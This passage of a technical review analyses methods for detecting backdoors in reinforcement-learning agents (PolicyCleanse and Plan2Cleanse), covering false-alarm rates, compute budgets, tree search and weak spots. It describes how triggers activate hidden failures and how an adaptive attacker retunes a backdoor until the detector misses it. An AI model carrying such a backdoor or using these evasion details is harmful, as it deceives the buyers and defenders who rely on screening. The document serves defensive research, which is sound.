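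But the comparison favoured the clean agents. In Run To Goal and You Shall Not Pass, Guo and colleagues used feed-forward networks for the clean agents and LSTMs for the Trojan agents. A feed-forward network has no memory, so once the opponent stops, the opponent's earlier movements can affect it only through the players' positions and momentum. An LSTM's memory could keep it in a confused state for longer, even without a backdoor. The Trojan agents were also trained by imitation, while the clean agents were trained by PPO. A better control would be a clean LSTM trained by imitation on games without a trigger.

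Sumo was the only game in which both the Trojan and clean agents were LSTMs, and the search found no triggers in the clean agents there either. This is the best evidence that memory alone does not cause false alarms, but it comes from a single game in which the Trojan agents were unusually fragile.

The pause may also fail to remove every natural weakness, because an opponent that has dropped into a confusing posture keeps that posture while it lies motionless. Gleave and colleagues found that an opponent exerting no force almost never won in You Shall Not Pass, but that opponent had not first moved into a position chosen to confuse the victim. They also found that activity in the victim's network varied more from step to step against their adversaries than against normal opponents. This hints that continued movement matters, in which case the pause would help. A defender could test this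 by masking the opponent during the pause. If the agent recovers, it was reacting to the sight of its opponent. If it keeps failing, it is more likely to be acting on its memory of a trigger, provided that the opponent has not knocked it off balance.

The amount of searching matters too. If one training iteration is one 60-step episode, as Chen and colleagues appear to count them, 2,500 iterations amount to 150,000 steps per seed. Gleave and colleagues used 20 million. A defender who searches longer to find better-hidden backdoors may also start to find natural weaknesses. The more effective search by Chen and colleagues found nothing in clean agents, but it also used short sequences.

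Tests based on reward can also mistake sabotage for a backdoor in games where one player can lower the other's score. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), adversaries trained to reduce their victims' reward in a coin-collecting game stopped collecting coins, and every victim scored zero. The ant test in PolicyCleanse guards against the simplest form of this sabotage because it compares the target's reward with what the target earns against a passive opponent. It protects less against a probing policy that ends its 40 steps standing in the target's way.

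### How false alarms accumulate

Under the one-success rule, a single accidental success is enough to flag a clean agent. Let p be the probability that the search succeeds by accident on one seed of a clean agent. If the n seeds are independent, the probability of at least one accidental success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The earlier example of a 39% false-alarm rate is the case of p = 0.1% and n = 500. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

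| Accidental successes per seed | 3 seeds | 60 seeds | 500 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 39% |
| 0.6% | 1.8% | 30% | 95% |

The last row is relevant because a clean result on 500 seeds cannot rule it out. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with no accidents, set the probability of seeing none to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%

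An agent with this accident rate would pass a test of 500 seeds only 5% of the time, so higher rates are implausible. Any lower rate remains possible, including 0.1%, which would cause a false alarm in 39% of such tests.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 clean agents per game, which gives a tighter limit if each agent was tested with all 500 seeds. With no false alarms in 50 agents, the share of clean agents wrongly flagged is probably below 5.8%. Combining all four games would lower the limit to 1.5%, but only if the games have the same false-alarm rate, which is doubtful because ants and humanoids respond very differently to adversarial policies.

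A stricter rule, such as requiring success on at least 10 of the 500 seeds, would reduce accidental alarms with little loss of detection. Even if the accident rate p is as high as 0.6%, only about 0.1% of tests would reach 10 successes by accident. A Trojan agent with the lowest detection rate in the original experiments, 11.6%, would produce 58 successes on average, so the test would almost never miss it. The 10% threshold in the 2022 version of the paper was too strict for such an agent, which would fall short of it by chance about 15% of the time.

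However, these calculations treat accidents as independent, and accidents caused by a natural weakness probably aren't. The results for the Sumo victims suggest that only some clean agents have a serious weakness. An agent that does might fail on many seeds and exceed even the stricter threshold. A defender would learn more about how common these agents are by testing many clean agents on a few seeds each than by testing one agent on 500.

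The chance that a flagged agent has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. Half of the agents in the experiment were Trojan agents, but a buyer would probably meet far fewer. Suppose that 1 in 100 supplied agents has a backdoor, that the search detects every backdoor, and that it wrongly flags 5.8% of clean agents, the highest rate consistent with the 50 clean results in one game. Out of 10,000 agents, the search would flag all 100 Trojan agents and about 570 clean ones, so only about one flagged agent in seven would have a backdoor. The buyer might reasonably reject every flagged agent, since an agent that collapses after a few legal movements is unsafe whatever the cause, but an alarm alone would be poor grounds for accusing the supplier of sabotage.

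## What does a probing run cost, and why?

Guo and colleagues timed PolicyCleanse on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018. 2,500 training iterations took 357 minutes for ants and 381 minutes for humanoids, or about nine seconds per iteration for either body. The first 1,000 iterations, which are usually enough to find a trigger, took 138 minutes for ants and 154 for humanoids. The paper does not specify whether these times cover one environment seed or a batch of seeds running in parallel, which greatly affects how much computing time to budget for.

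### What six hours of computing buys

Environment steps are a better measure of cost than minutes because they don't depend on the hardware. The largest number of steps that a search can use is

A × S × I × K × (N + M)

where A is the number of target agents, S the number of seeds per agent, I the number of training iterations per seed, and K the number of trajectories (short games) that the probing policy plays in each iteration. N and M are the lengths of the performing and observing phases, so N + M is 60 steps for humanoids and 90 for ants. Ants also need 500 reference runs to set the reward threshold, which adds 25,000 steps per agent if each run lasts 50 steps. The actual cost can be lower, because the search on a seed can stop as soon as it finds a pseudo-trigger.

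Guo and colleagues give every value in the formula except K. Their pseudocode collects N + M steps per iteration, which is one trajectory and implies K = 1. At that value, a search of 2,500 iterations on one seed takes 150,000 steps for a humanoid and 225,000 for an ant.

PPO usually learns from much larger batches. Guo and colleagues report their clipping range and discount factor but not their batch size. Stable Baselines3, the library they cite, collects 2,048 actions before each update by default. A humanoid trajectory contains only 10 actions by the probing policy, so that batch would require about 205 trajectories, and one seed would take about 31 million steps instead of 150,000. For ants, it would require about 51 trajectories, and one seed would take about 11.5 million steps.

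The re-test by Chen and colleagues suggests the smaller figure is right. They gave PolicyCleanse 1,000 episodes per seed on humanoids and found triggers on 60.9% of seeds, which they say fits the original curve at 1,000 iterations. If each original iteration had contained 205 trajectories, 1,000 episodes would have been fewer than five iterations, and the re-test should have found triggers on far fewer seeds.

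But if K is 1, the reported times can hardly be for a single seed. If they were, a 60-step humanoid trajectory would take nine seconds, or fewer than seven steps per second, whereas MuJoCo usually simulates hundreds or thousands of steps per second on one processor core. Guo and colleagues also searched 60 seeds for each of 50 agents to test each waiting time. At 381 minutes per search, those 3,000 searches would take one card more than two years.

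The times therefore probably cover many seeds at once. If they cover all 500, the whole test of one agent takes six hours. The simulator would then have run about 3,300 steps per second for humanoids and 5,300 for ants, which is plausible for a machine with many processor cores. If the times cover only one seed, the same test would take about four months on one card.

### How many seeds a defender needs

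Few defenders would need all 500 seeds. Let p be the probability that the search finds a trigger on one seed of a Trojan agent. If the seeds are independent, the search fails on all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To detect the backdoor 99% of the time, the defender needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The lowest success rates in the conference version of the paper were 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids, which require 38 and 11 seeds respectively. Yet three seeds were enough to detect every backdoor in that paper. The table shows how much the required number of seeds depends on p.

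| Source of the success rate | p | Seeds for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate for ants, 2023 | 11.6% | 38 |
| Lowest rate for humanoids, 2023 | 36.6% | 11 |
| Lowest rate in any game, 2022 | 46.7% | 8 |
| Chen and colleagues, ants | 59.5% | 6 |
| Chen and colleagues, humanoids | 60.9% | 5 |
| One-seed detection in three of the four games | about 80% | 3 |

The gap comes mostly from the weaker backdoors added in 2023. The 2022 version of the paper tested only fast-failing agents, and its lowest success rate after 2,000 iterations was 46.7%. A defender doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect, so it is safer to budget for the larger numbers.

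The number of episodes needed also depends on the length of each search. Chen and colleagues attribute the 80% success rate for humanoids to a budget of 3,000 episodes per seed, compared with 60.9% in their own runs of 1,000. At these rates, reaching 99% detection would take three long searches (9,000 episodes) or five short ones (5,000 episodes). The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different sets of agents, but it suggests that a defender should try more seeds before running each search for longer.

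The formula also assumes that p is the same for every agent, but agents can differ widely around the same average. Suppose the search finds half of all backdoors on 23.2% of seeds and never finds the other half. The average is still 11.6%, but no number of seeds would detect more than half of the Trojan agents. Chen and colleagues also tested PolicyCleanse on Trojan agents that control a simulated wireless network. For the backdoors that responded least often to their triggers, the average success rate was 12.1% and the standard deviation was 13.3 percentage points. Sampling error over 500 seeds would be about 1.5 points, so most of the spread probably reflects differences between agents. For an agent with a success rate of 2%, the search would need 228 seeds.

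The budgets below are for one agent. They combine the number of seeds with the cost formula and assume one trajectory per iteration. The last column shows how long one 2080 Ti would take under the pessimistic reading that the reported times cover only one seed.

| Search | Seeds | Iterations per seed | Environment steps | Time if run seed by seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, typical backdoor | 3 | 1,000 | 180,000 | 8 hours |
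| Humanoid, weak backdoor | 11 | 2,000 | 1.3 million | 2.3 days |
| Humanoid, full test | 500 | 2,500 | 75 million | 132 days |
| Ant, typical backdoor | 3 | 1,000 | 270,000 | 7 hours |
| Ant, weak backdoor | 38 | 2,000 | 6.8 million | 7.5 days |
| Ant, full test | 500 | 2,500 | 112.5 million | 124 days |

Gleave and colleagues trained each adversarial opponent for 20 million steps. A PolicyCleanse search for a weak backdoor takes about a third as many steps for ants and a fifteenth as many for humanoids, while the full test of 500 seeds takes about four to six times as many. Each probing policy needs few steps because it only has to produce a short movement from one starting position, whereas an adversarial policy has to win whole games from many starting positions.

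### Why the search needs so many steps

A probing run needs many episodes largely because each one provides little information. The final reward has only two possible values, so it provides at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. Random movements activate a humanoid's backdoor in roughly one episode in 33,000. At that rate, the final reward provides about 0.0005 bits per episode, or half a bit over 1,000 episodes. The probing policy would have to use this to learn 170 numbers, one for each of 17 joints at each of 10 steps. For an ant, it would have to learn 320.

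The target's reward at each step of the performing phase provides some further information, which may be why PolicyCleanse did far better than random movements on humanoids. On ants it did barely better, so training the probing policy for 1,000 episodes per seed added almost nothing. A defender checking ants could play random sequences instead, which need no network or updates and can all run in parallel.

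PPO also makes poor use of its episodes, because it discards each batch after a few passes. This is sensible when old experience soon becomes misleading, but in PolicyCleanse the target is frozen and the seed is fixed, so a sequence that hurt the target in the tenth episode would usually hurt it just as much in the thousandth. An off-policy algorithm, which stores old experience and keeps learning from it, seems better suited. If each batch contains a single trajectory, every PPO update for a humanoid also depends on just 10 actions from one game, so chance has a large influence on each update.

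Credit for the probing policy's movements also arrives late, which is a particular handicap for ants, whose performing phase is four times as long as a humanoid's. The wait before the final reward takes up most of the simulation, at 50 of the 60 steps in a humanoid trajectory and 50 of the 90 in an ant trajectory. Of the 150,000 steps in a full humanoid search on one seed, only 25,000 provide actions for PPO to learn from. The defender can end the wait early when a humanoid falls, but most episodes fail and have to run to the end. Shortening the wait for every episode would save steps but miss some backdoors, since detection was best at 50 steps.

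Little of this work can be reused in the next search. Guo and colleagues train a separate probing policy for each seed and each agent, so with 11 seeds, 11 policies must each learn to move a humanoid's body. Running the searches in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total steps. A defender could try to save steps by replaying any pseudo-trigger already found on other seeds or agents before starting a new search, since a replay takes only 60 or 90 steps. This might work well against an attacker who puts the same backdoor into many agents. It would be less useful in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where each Trojan agent had its own random trigger.

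Clean agents take the most computation to test. A search can stop when it finds a trigger, but on a clean agent it normally runs to its limit. Suppose the defender searches one seed at a time and allows up to 38 seeds for an ant. With a success rate of 11.6% per seed, the search would use about 8.5 seeds on average for an ant with a backdoor and all 38 for a clean one. For humanoids, the corresponding numbers are 2.7 and 11 seeds. Most supplied agents are presumably clean, so nearly all of the computation for screening would go to testing agents that have no backdoor.

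### The combination-lock problem

Reinforcement learning researchers often use a combination lock to explain why a search with rare rewards is hard. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If the lock gives no response until all four digits are right, a person may have to try every combination to open it. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the person can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 attempts. Each extra dial multiplies the maximum number of attempts by ten without the clicks, but adds only ten attempts with them.

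Like the silent lock, a backdoor that responds only to an exact sequence gives no sign when part of the sequence is right. If the opponent has two choices at each step and the trigger lasts 25 steps, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sequences, and each extra step doubles the number. If every correct choice lowered the target's reward a little, 50 attempts would be enough. For a humanoid with two settings for each of its 17 joints, the same feedback would reduce the search from the 10¹²⁸ sequences calculated earlier to 17 × 25 × 2 = 850 attempts.

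Trigger smoothness helps partly because sequences close to the trigger also activate the backdoor. In the 25-step example, suppose any sequence with at most five wrong choices works. About 68,000 sequences then activate the backdoor, and a random attempt succeeds about once in 490 tries instead of once in 34 million.

Tolerance alone does not stop the exponential growth. If the trigger is twice as long and the backdoor tolerates twice as many mistakes, a random attempt succeeds only about once in 84,000 tries. The search also needs a signal that it is getting closer to the trigger. Smoothness can provide one, but the signal has to be strong enough to detect. A policy that succeeds once in 10,000 episodes is ten times better than one that succeeds once in 100,000, but a search of 2,500 episodes would probably produce no successes with either.

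The wireless-network experiments show how much this feedback matters. Chen and colleagues divided their Trojan agents into three groups by how reliably the trigger activated the backdoor, and gave random search and PolicyCleanse up to 1,000 episodes per seed:

| How often the trigger works | Random search | PolicyCleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% |
| Sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% |
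| Rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% |

Random search did about equally badly on all three groups, so the odds of finding a trigger by chance hardly differed between them. PolicyCleanse did very well when the agent responded reliably to the trigger and poorly when it did not, probably because an unreliable backdoor gives misleading feedback. If the right sequence works only one time in ten, PPO updates will discourage it nine times out of ten, and the search may move away from it before it first works.

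In MuJoCo agents, Guo and colleagues found longer triggers easier to detect, although the lock analogy implies the opposite. The probing policy always acted for the same number of steps, so a longer trigger did not enlarge the space it had to search. The Trojan agents also seem to respond to general features of a movement, and a longer trigger may give them more of those features to learn. The exponential growth is in N, the length of the defender's own sequences, and applies to backdoors that demand a close match throughout.

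### Is it cheap compared with training an agent?

Guo and colleagues justify the computation by noting that detection takes a few thousand iterations, while training an agent from scratch takes millions. This is a fair argument for someone checking a single agent, since three seeds of 2,500 iterations total 7,500, less than 1% of even one million. The argument still holds if removing a backdoor adds two to four hours of fine-tuning.

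The comparison is less favourable for their full test. Five hundred seeds of 2,500 iterations make 1.25 million iterations for one agent, which is in the same range as the training cost they cite. An iteration of ordinary training may also involve far more simulation than an iteration of probing, so environment steps are again the better measure. The 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues used were less than 3% of what their victims' training had taken, so the victims must have needed at least 670 million. Taking that as a rough price for an agent of this kind, the budgets above compare as follows:

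| Search per agent | Steps | Agents screened for the cost of training one |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 11 seeds | 1.3 million | about 500 |
| Ant, 38 seeds | 6.8 million | about 100 |
| Humanoid, 500 seeds | 75 million | about 9 |
| Ant, 500 seeds | 112.5 million | about 6 |

A company that screens a few agents a year would therefore spend little compared with training its own agents. A public repository that hosts thousands would spend as much as several training runs cost, even on the moderate budgets, and would have to repeat the search whenever a supplier updated an agent. It could spend less by starting with three seeds per agent. At the lowest success rates, this would catch about 75% of weak backdoors in humanoids but only 31% in ants, so it would work better as a first check than as the basis for a final decision.

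Comparing a probing run with training also doesn't help a defender who has already decided to buy an agent. That defender needs to know whether another detection method would give the same assurance with less computation. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 765 steps per trigger for PolicyCleanse on humanoids and 1,296 on ants, far below the full budgets, but these averages don't include the steps needed to clear an agent that has no trigger.

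The physics simulation is probably the bottleneck in a probing run, so replacing the 2080 Ti with a newer graphics card would help less than the card's age suggests. The standard version of MuJoCo runs on the main processor, and a probing policy has at most about 30,000 weights, which is tiny for a graphics card. Simulators that run on the graphics card, such as Nvidia's Isaac Lab, can simulate thousands of robots at once, which suits a search made up of independent seeds. They could cut the hours substantially if the defender can move the game and the target agent to the new simulator without changing how the agent behaves.

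Attackers who want to evade PolicyCleanse also have to run its search. Guo and colleagues built an adaptive attack that runs PolicyCleanse against each new version of the Trojan agent and adjusts the backdoor according to whether the search succeeds. The attack took 10 to 13 rounds, with up to 5,000 search iterations in each. At the reported speed, a full round takes 12 to 13 hours, so the searches would take about a week at most. But the attacker only has to do this once for an agent that they can supply to many buyers, while every buyer who wants to check it independently has to run their own search.

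## Can tree search find the same triggers with fewer interactions?

Plan2Cleanse replaces the probing policy with a tree search. The search keeps a score for every opponent action it has tried, whereas PPO discards its experience after each update. In tests that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, the tree search found triggers on many more environment seeds than PolicyCleanse in four of five settings, and on about as many in the fifth. Both methods had up to 1,000 episodes per seed.

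### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search chooses a sequence of moves by simulating many possible futures. KataGo and other strong Go programs use versions of it. The root of the tree is the starting position, each branch is a move, and each node is the position that follows. A complete tree would contain every possible game, so the algorithm extends the tree mainly where results look promising. It repeats four stages:

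1. Selection: follow existing branches from the root to a node that is worth extending.
2. Expansion: try a new move from that node and add the resulting position to the tree.
3. Rollout: play on from there with random moves or a simple policy, and add up the rewards.
4. Backup: go back along the path to the root and update the score of every move on it.

Selection has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the search has barely tried. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used tree search to find failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Their search follows the branch with the highest value of

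Q + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where Q is the branch's average result so far, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has followed the branch, and c sets the amount of exploration. With c = 1 and 100 visits to a node, the second term is 0.30 for a branch that the search has followed 50 times and 1.52 for one that it has followed twice. A neglected branch therefore gets another chance unless its results are much worse.

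Tree search works well in Go, where each position offers a limited number of moves. A humanoid's action is 17 continuous numbers, so every node has infinitely many possible branches, and a search that always tried a new one would never get past the first step. Lee and colleagues limit the number of branches at a node to k × N^α, where N is the number of times the search has visited the node. With their settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node with 1,000 visits can have about 177 branches. The search picks each new branch at random, regardless of which earlier ones did well.

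### How Plan2Cleanse searches for a trigger

In Plan2Cleanse, each node is a state of the simulator and each branch is one action by the opponent. The target agent responds at every step but does not learn. A sequence of T opponent actions has the score

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · (−R_T(t)), summed from t = 1 to T

where R_T(t) is again the target's reward and γ the discount factor. Unlike PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse adds no final reward of +1,000 or −1,000. Chen and colleagues set T to 10 for humanoids and 60 for ants.

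To choose a new action at a node, the search samples from the whole action space with probability ω. Otherwise it samples from the Voronoi cell of the best action tried at that node, which contains every point closer to that action than to any other tried there. Each new sample divides the cell further, so the search gradually concentrates on the most promising part of the space.

The program can sample from the cell without calculating its boundaries. It draws a random point and keeps it only if the best action is its nearest neighbour among the actions already tried. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) recommends drawing these points from a bell curve centred on the best action. This helps a great deal in high dimensions, where uniform samples from the cell would hardly be concentrated at all. For example, if a humanoid node has ten actions with equally large cells, each cell fills a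 tenth of the space. In 17 dimensions, a cube of that volume is still 87% as wide as the whole space in every direction. Chen and colleagues use a sampling radius of 0.1, which presumably keeps new samples close to the best action.

After a rollout, Plan2Cleanse updates each action on the path using the best continuation found so far:

Q(s_t, a_t) ← −R_T(t) + γ · max Q(s_t+1, a_t+1)

where s_t is the simulator state at step t, a_t is the opponent's action, and the maximum covers all the actions tried from the next state. Ordinary tree search takes an average over continuations instead. An average is sensible when the search cannot control what happens next, but here the defender chooses every opponent action. If one continuation makes the target collapse, it doesn't matter that 20 others had no effect.

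Taking the maximum score favours lucky results. If 100 continuations are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1, the highest will be about 2.5 above the true value. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* notes that earlier work had extended this kind of sampling to trees only for deterministic problems, where the same actions always have the same result. A fixed seed and a frozen target make the problem nearly deterministic, provided the target does not choose its actions at random.

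Plan2Cleanse also replays promising sequences and accepts only those that meet the test for a trigger, such as a humanoid falling. A replay should expose most sequences that scored well by luck. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the success rate barely changed over 30 seeds, and there were no false positives in 100,000 evaluation episodes.

### A two-step example

Suppose the opponent has a single joint, which it can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and the search looks two steps ahead without discounting. The scores below are invented. Each is the target's reward with the sign reversed, so a higher score means the target plays worse.

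| Try | First action | Second action | Score at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6, from the whole range | Rollout | −1.0, −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.4, from the whole range | Rollout | −0.6, −0.6 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8, from the best cell | Rollout | −0.2, −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8, already in the tree | −0.5, new | −0.2, +5.0 | +4.8 |

After two samples, the boundary between the cells lies halfway between −0.6 and 0.4, at −0.1. The action 0.4 has the better score, so the third sample comes from the range between −0.1 and 1. It happens to be 0.8, which scores better still. The best cell now runs from 0.6 to 1, a fifth of the original range.

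On the fourth try, the search returns to the state that followed action 0.8 and adds a second action, −0.5, and the target falls. The maximum rule raises the score of action 0.8 from −0.5 to +4.8, whereas averaging the two tries would have raised it only to +2.15. The search then replays both actions from the start to confirm the fall.

PPO would also have made 0.8 more likely after the third try, but only slightly, and the probing policy would have had to produce 0.8 again by chance before it could try a different second action. Tree search can repeat exactly the same first action and change only the second, and it has no network to train.

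### The one-step version for image patches

The tree has one level when the trigger is in an Atari frame. Chen and colleagues divide the frame into a 7 × 7 grid, paint over one square at a time using the surrounding pixels, and check whether the target changes its action. If painting over exactly one square changes the action, that square gets a vote. Over 1,000 frames, the region with the trigger received 70% to 94% of the votes, depending on the shape of the patch.

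Unlike the search for opponent movements, this method can only locate a trigger that is already on the screen. In their test, Chen and colleagues put the patch on about a tenth of the frames. A defender whose frames are all clean would learn nothing about the trigger. The number of votes can also be very small. One patch received 14 of 15 votes, while a single square received 9 of 18 votes when a clean agent faced the same kind of frames. Chen and colleagues do not count that square as a trigger because it did not receive more than half of the votes.

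### How often each method found a trigger

For the opponent-movement tests, Chen and colleagues trained ten Trojan policies per environment with the BACKDOORL method, mixing 2,000 ordinary episodes with 500 that contained the trigger. Some triggers were hand-designed movements, such as bending one limb, and others were random action sequences. The ants and humanoids played Run To Goal. In the simulated wireless network, the opponent is a user's device that sends a sequence of signal measurements to make the network's controller malfunction. The three wireless groups differ in how reliably the trigger works.

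The table gives the trigger detection success rate over 500 seeds, with the standard deviation after each mean. The control in the first row is a Trojan agent that never meets its trigger.

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Wireless, almost always works | Wireless, sometimes works | Wireless, rarely works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random search | 58.6 ± 23.5% | 3.0 ± 2.1% | 1.3 ± 0.6% | 2.0 ± 0.6% | 1.5 ± 0.8% |
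| PolicyCleanse | 59.5 ± 17.5% | 60.9 ± 8.3% | 94.9 ± 1.6% | 48.4 ± 20.8% | 12.1 ± 13.3% |
| Plan2Cleanse | 94.6 ± 3.2% | 99.7 ± 1.0% | 93.6 ± 2.7% | 90.6 ± 6.5% | 73.5 ± 17.8% |

PolicyCleanse's lead of 1.3 percentage points on the most reliable wireless backdoors could easily be due to chance. If the standard deviations describe variation between ten policies, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point. The other gaps between the two methods are far too large to be due to chance.

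In the wireless network, Plan2Cleanse's advantage grows as the backdoor becomes less reliable, from 0 to 42 and then 61 points. The maximum rule may explain this, because one success permanently raises the score of the actions that led to it, whereas PPO's next few updates can undo what it learned from a success. Plan2Cleanse's advantage was also larger for devices far from the base station, where the legitimate signal is weak. It found triggers for these devices on 72% of seeds, compared with 40% for PolicyCleanse. The two methods did about equally well for nearby devices.

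The random search on ants did almost as well as PolicyCleanse, and the original PolicyCleanse experiments had no such baseline for Trojan agents. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ant's movements are more constrained, so random ones are more likely to resemble a trigger. The threshold for ants could also produce some successes by chance. If normal rewards followed a bell curve, about 3% of seeds would yield an outlier in 1,000 random episodes, far below 58.6%. The large standard deviation suggests that some ant backdoors are very easy to activate at random and others much harder, so a test using only the easy ones would make any detector look good.

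Random search is also an easy baseline to improve. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) chooses which random tests to run first using prior knowledge of what makes a task difficult. On four benchmarks, this reduced testing effort by more than half compared with ordinary random testing. The paper argues that rewards are a poor guide to the failures of well-trained agents, whose rewards stay high almost everywhere. A backdoor that responds only to a near-exact trigger would cause the same difficulty for PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse.

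### What "46 steps per trigger" can mean

Chen and colleagues report that Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 environment steps per trigger on humanoids, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. On ants, the averages were 384 and 1,296. These averages imply that PolicyCleanse needs about 17 times as many steps as tree search on humanoids and three times as many on ants, but they are hard to reconcile with the success rates.

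The reported averages cannot include the seeds on which a search failed. PolicyCleanse found a humanoid trigger on 60.9% of seeds, so for each success there were 0.64 seeds on which it used all 1,000 episodes and found nothing. These failures add about 640 episodes per success, or about 38,500 steps at 60 steps each, which is 50 times the reported average. The same calculation for Plan2Cleanse on ants adds 57 episodes, or about 3,400 steps at a depth of 60, compared with a reported average of 384.

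Even for successful seeds, 46 steps seems very low. A fast-failing humanoid in BACKDOORL took 54 steps on average to lose this game. It may fall some time before it loses, but 46 steps would still allow few, if any, failed attempts. The figure may be low because Chen and colleagues left out the steps spent waiting for a fall, or because they counted many triggers on the same seed. For example, a search that finds 217 triggers in 1,000 episodes of ten steps uses about 46 steps per trigger, however many steps it took to find the first.

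The average reported for PolicyCleanse, 765 steps, has a similar problem. At 60 steps per episode, that is about 13 episodes. But if its success rate rises to 80% after 3,000 episodes, roughly a quarter of the successes come after the first 1,000 episodes. The average can therefore cover only the easier seeds, unless it too counts repeated triggers.

The success rates give a more reliable comparison. The table shows how many episodes each method runs on failed seeds for every successful seed, with each seed limited to 1,000 episodes.

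| Setting | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 710 | 680 | 57 |
| Humanoid | 32,000 | 640 | 3 |
| Wireless, almost always works | 76,000 | 54 | 68 |
| Wireless, sometimes works | 49,000 | 1,070 | 100 |
| Wireless, rarely works | 66,000 | 7,300 | 360 |

On a clean agent, every search runs to its limit, so the saving depends on how many seeds the defender has to try. Under the seed formula and assumptions used earlier, tree search needs one seed instead of five to reach 99% detection for humanoids, two instead of six for ants, and four instead of 36 for the least reliable wireless backdoors. It therefore reduces the number of episodes needed to clear an agent by a factor of three to nine in most of these settings, but not for the most reliable wireless backdoors, where both methods need two seeds.

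### Was the comparison fair?

Chen and colleagues ran both methods themselves. They say PolicyCleanse reaches 80% on humanoids with three times as many episodes as they gave it. Giving both methods the same budget is a reasonable way to compare efficiency, and even 80% is well below the 99.7% that Plan2Cleanse reached with fewer episodes. A longer run of PolicyCleanse might narrow the gap on ants and in the wireless network, where there is no figure for a longer run. Their code is public, so others could check this.

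The wireless results also depend on how well Chen and colleagues adapted PolicyCleanse, which Guo and colleagues had tuned for ants and humanoids and never tested on a wireless network. A badly chosen length for the performing phase could lower its success rate. PolicyCleanse reached 94.9% on the most reliable backdoors, so the adaptation was at least adequate, but the best settings may differ for less reliable ones.

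The Trojan ants and humanoids all have fast-failing backdoors, which PolicyCleanse also found more easily than weaker ones. Plan2Cleanse's success rates of 94.6% and 99.7% may therefore overstate how often it would succeed for a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does.

The two methods also differ in how long the opponent can act. For ants, Plan2Cleanse searches over 60 steps of movement, compared with 40 in PolicyCleanse, and it has no separate observing phase in which the opponent pauses. Moving for longer gives the opponent more chances to activate the backdoor, but also to block or trip a clean agent. Without the pause, Plan2Cleanse may therefore be more likely to raise a false alarm.

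Chen and colleagues found no triggers when they ran the full search on clean agents. But they describe testing the benign model in each environment, and do not say how many independently trained clean agents they used. Guo and colleagues tested 50 clean agents per game. Natural weaknesses vary widely between agents, as seen in the Sumo victims of Gleave and colleagues, so testing one clean agent on many seeds would be much weaker evidence than testing many agents.

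Chen and colleagues count steps and episodes, which leaves out the time spent managing the tree. Lee and colleagues compared their tree search with random sampling by elapsed time for this reason. PolicyCleanse also spends time updating a neural network. The physics simulation probably takes most of the time in both methods, but a fair test would measure this.

### Are they the same triggers?

The sequences that Plan2Cleanse finds resemble the attacker's trigger more than ordinary play does, but they don't match it exactly. For each environment, Chen and colleagues compared one true trigger with 100 sequences from the search and 100 from a clean model's ordinary play. On humanoids, the average straight-line distance from the true trigger was 2.51 for the search's sequences and 3.70 for ordinary play. On ants, the distances were 1.88 and 2.38. Two other measures of distance also put the search's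 sequences closer to the trigger in all five settings.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the search recovers the real backdoor and not just any movement that makes the agent fail. Their evidence would be stronger if they had also measured how close random sequences are to the true trigger. A clean model moves with a purpose, such as running towards the goal, so random sequences might also be closer to the trigger than the clean model's movements are. It would also help to compare sequences that defeat a clean agent, if a longer search could find any.

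### Triggers that the search may miss

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tree search cannot explore every sequence and may miss rare triggers. With 1,000 episodes, each adding one action, the search could try two alternatives at every step for about nine steps (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 512 = 1,022). Two alternatives cover very little of an action space with 17 continuous dimensions. The search can succeed only because many sequences activate the backdoor and because it can focus most of its tries on a small part of the tree.

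They recommend repeating the search with different random seeds. This helps if each attempt has a reasonable chance of success, as with the wireless backdoors that rarely respond, but it helps little if the trigger has to match almost exactly.

Two experiments make it unclear how much the reward guides the search, even when the search succeeds. In the first, Chen and colleagues varied the exploration probability ω and found similar success rates over a wide range, so the balance between global and local sampling does not seem to matter much. In the second, they set the target's reward to zero at every step except the last, when it received +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Over 30 seeds, Plan2Cleanse still found a trigger almost every time with both bodies.

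The second result is surprising because a humanoid search covers only ten steps, far fewer than even a fast-failing humanoid usually takes to lose. Almost every sequence should therefore have scored zero, leaving the search with nothing to guide it. Yet tree search does better than random search, which succeeds on only 3% of humanoid seeds. Perhaps each simulation continued until the end of the game, in which case an episode takes far more than ten steps. Otherwise, something about tree search other than the reward must give it the advantage. Chen and colleagues could test these explanations by reporting the length of each simulation and by running the search with meaningless rewards.

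### Returning to an earlier state

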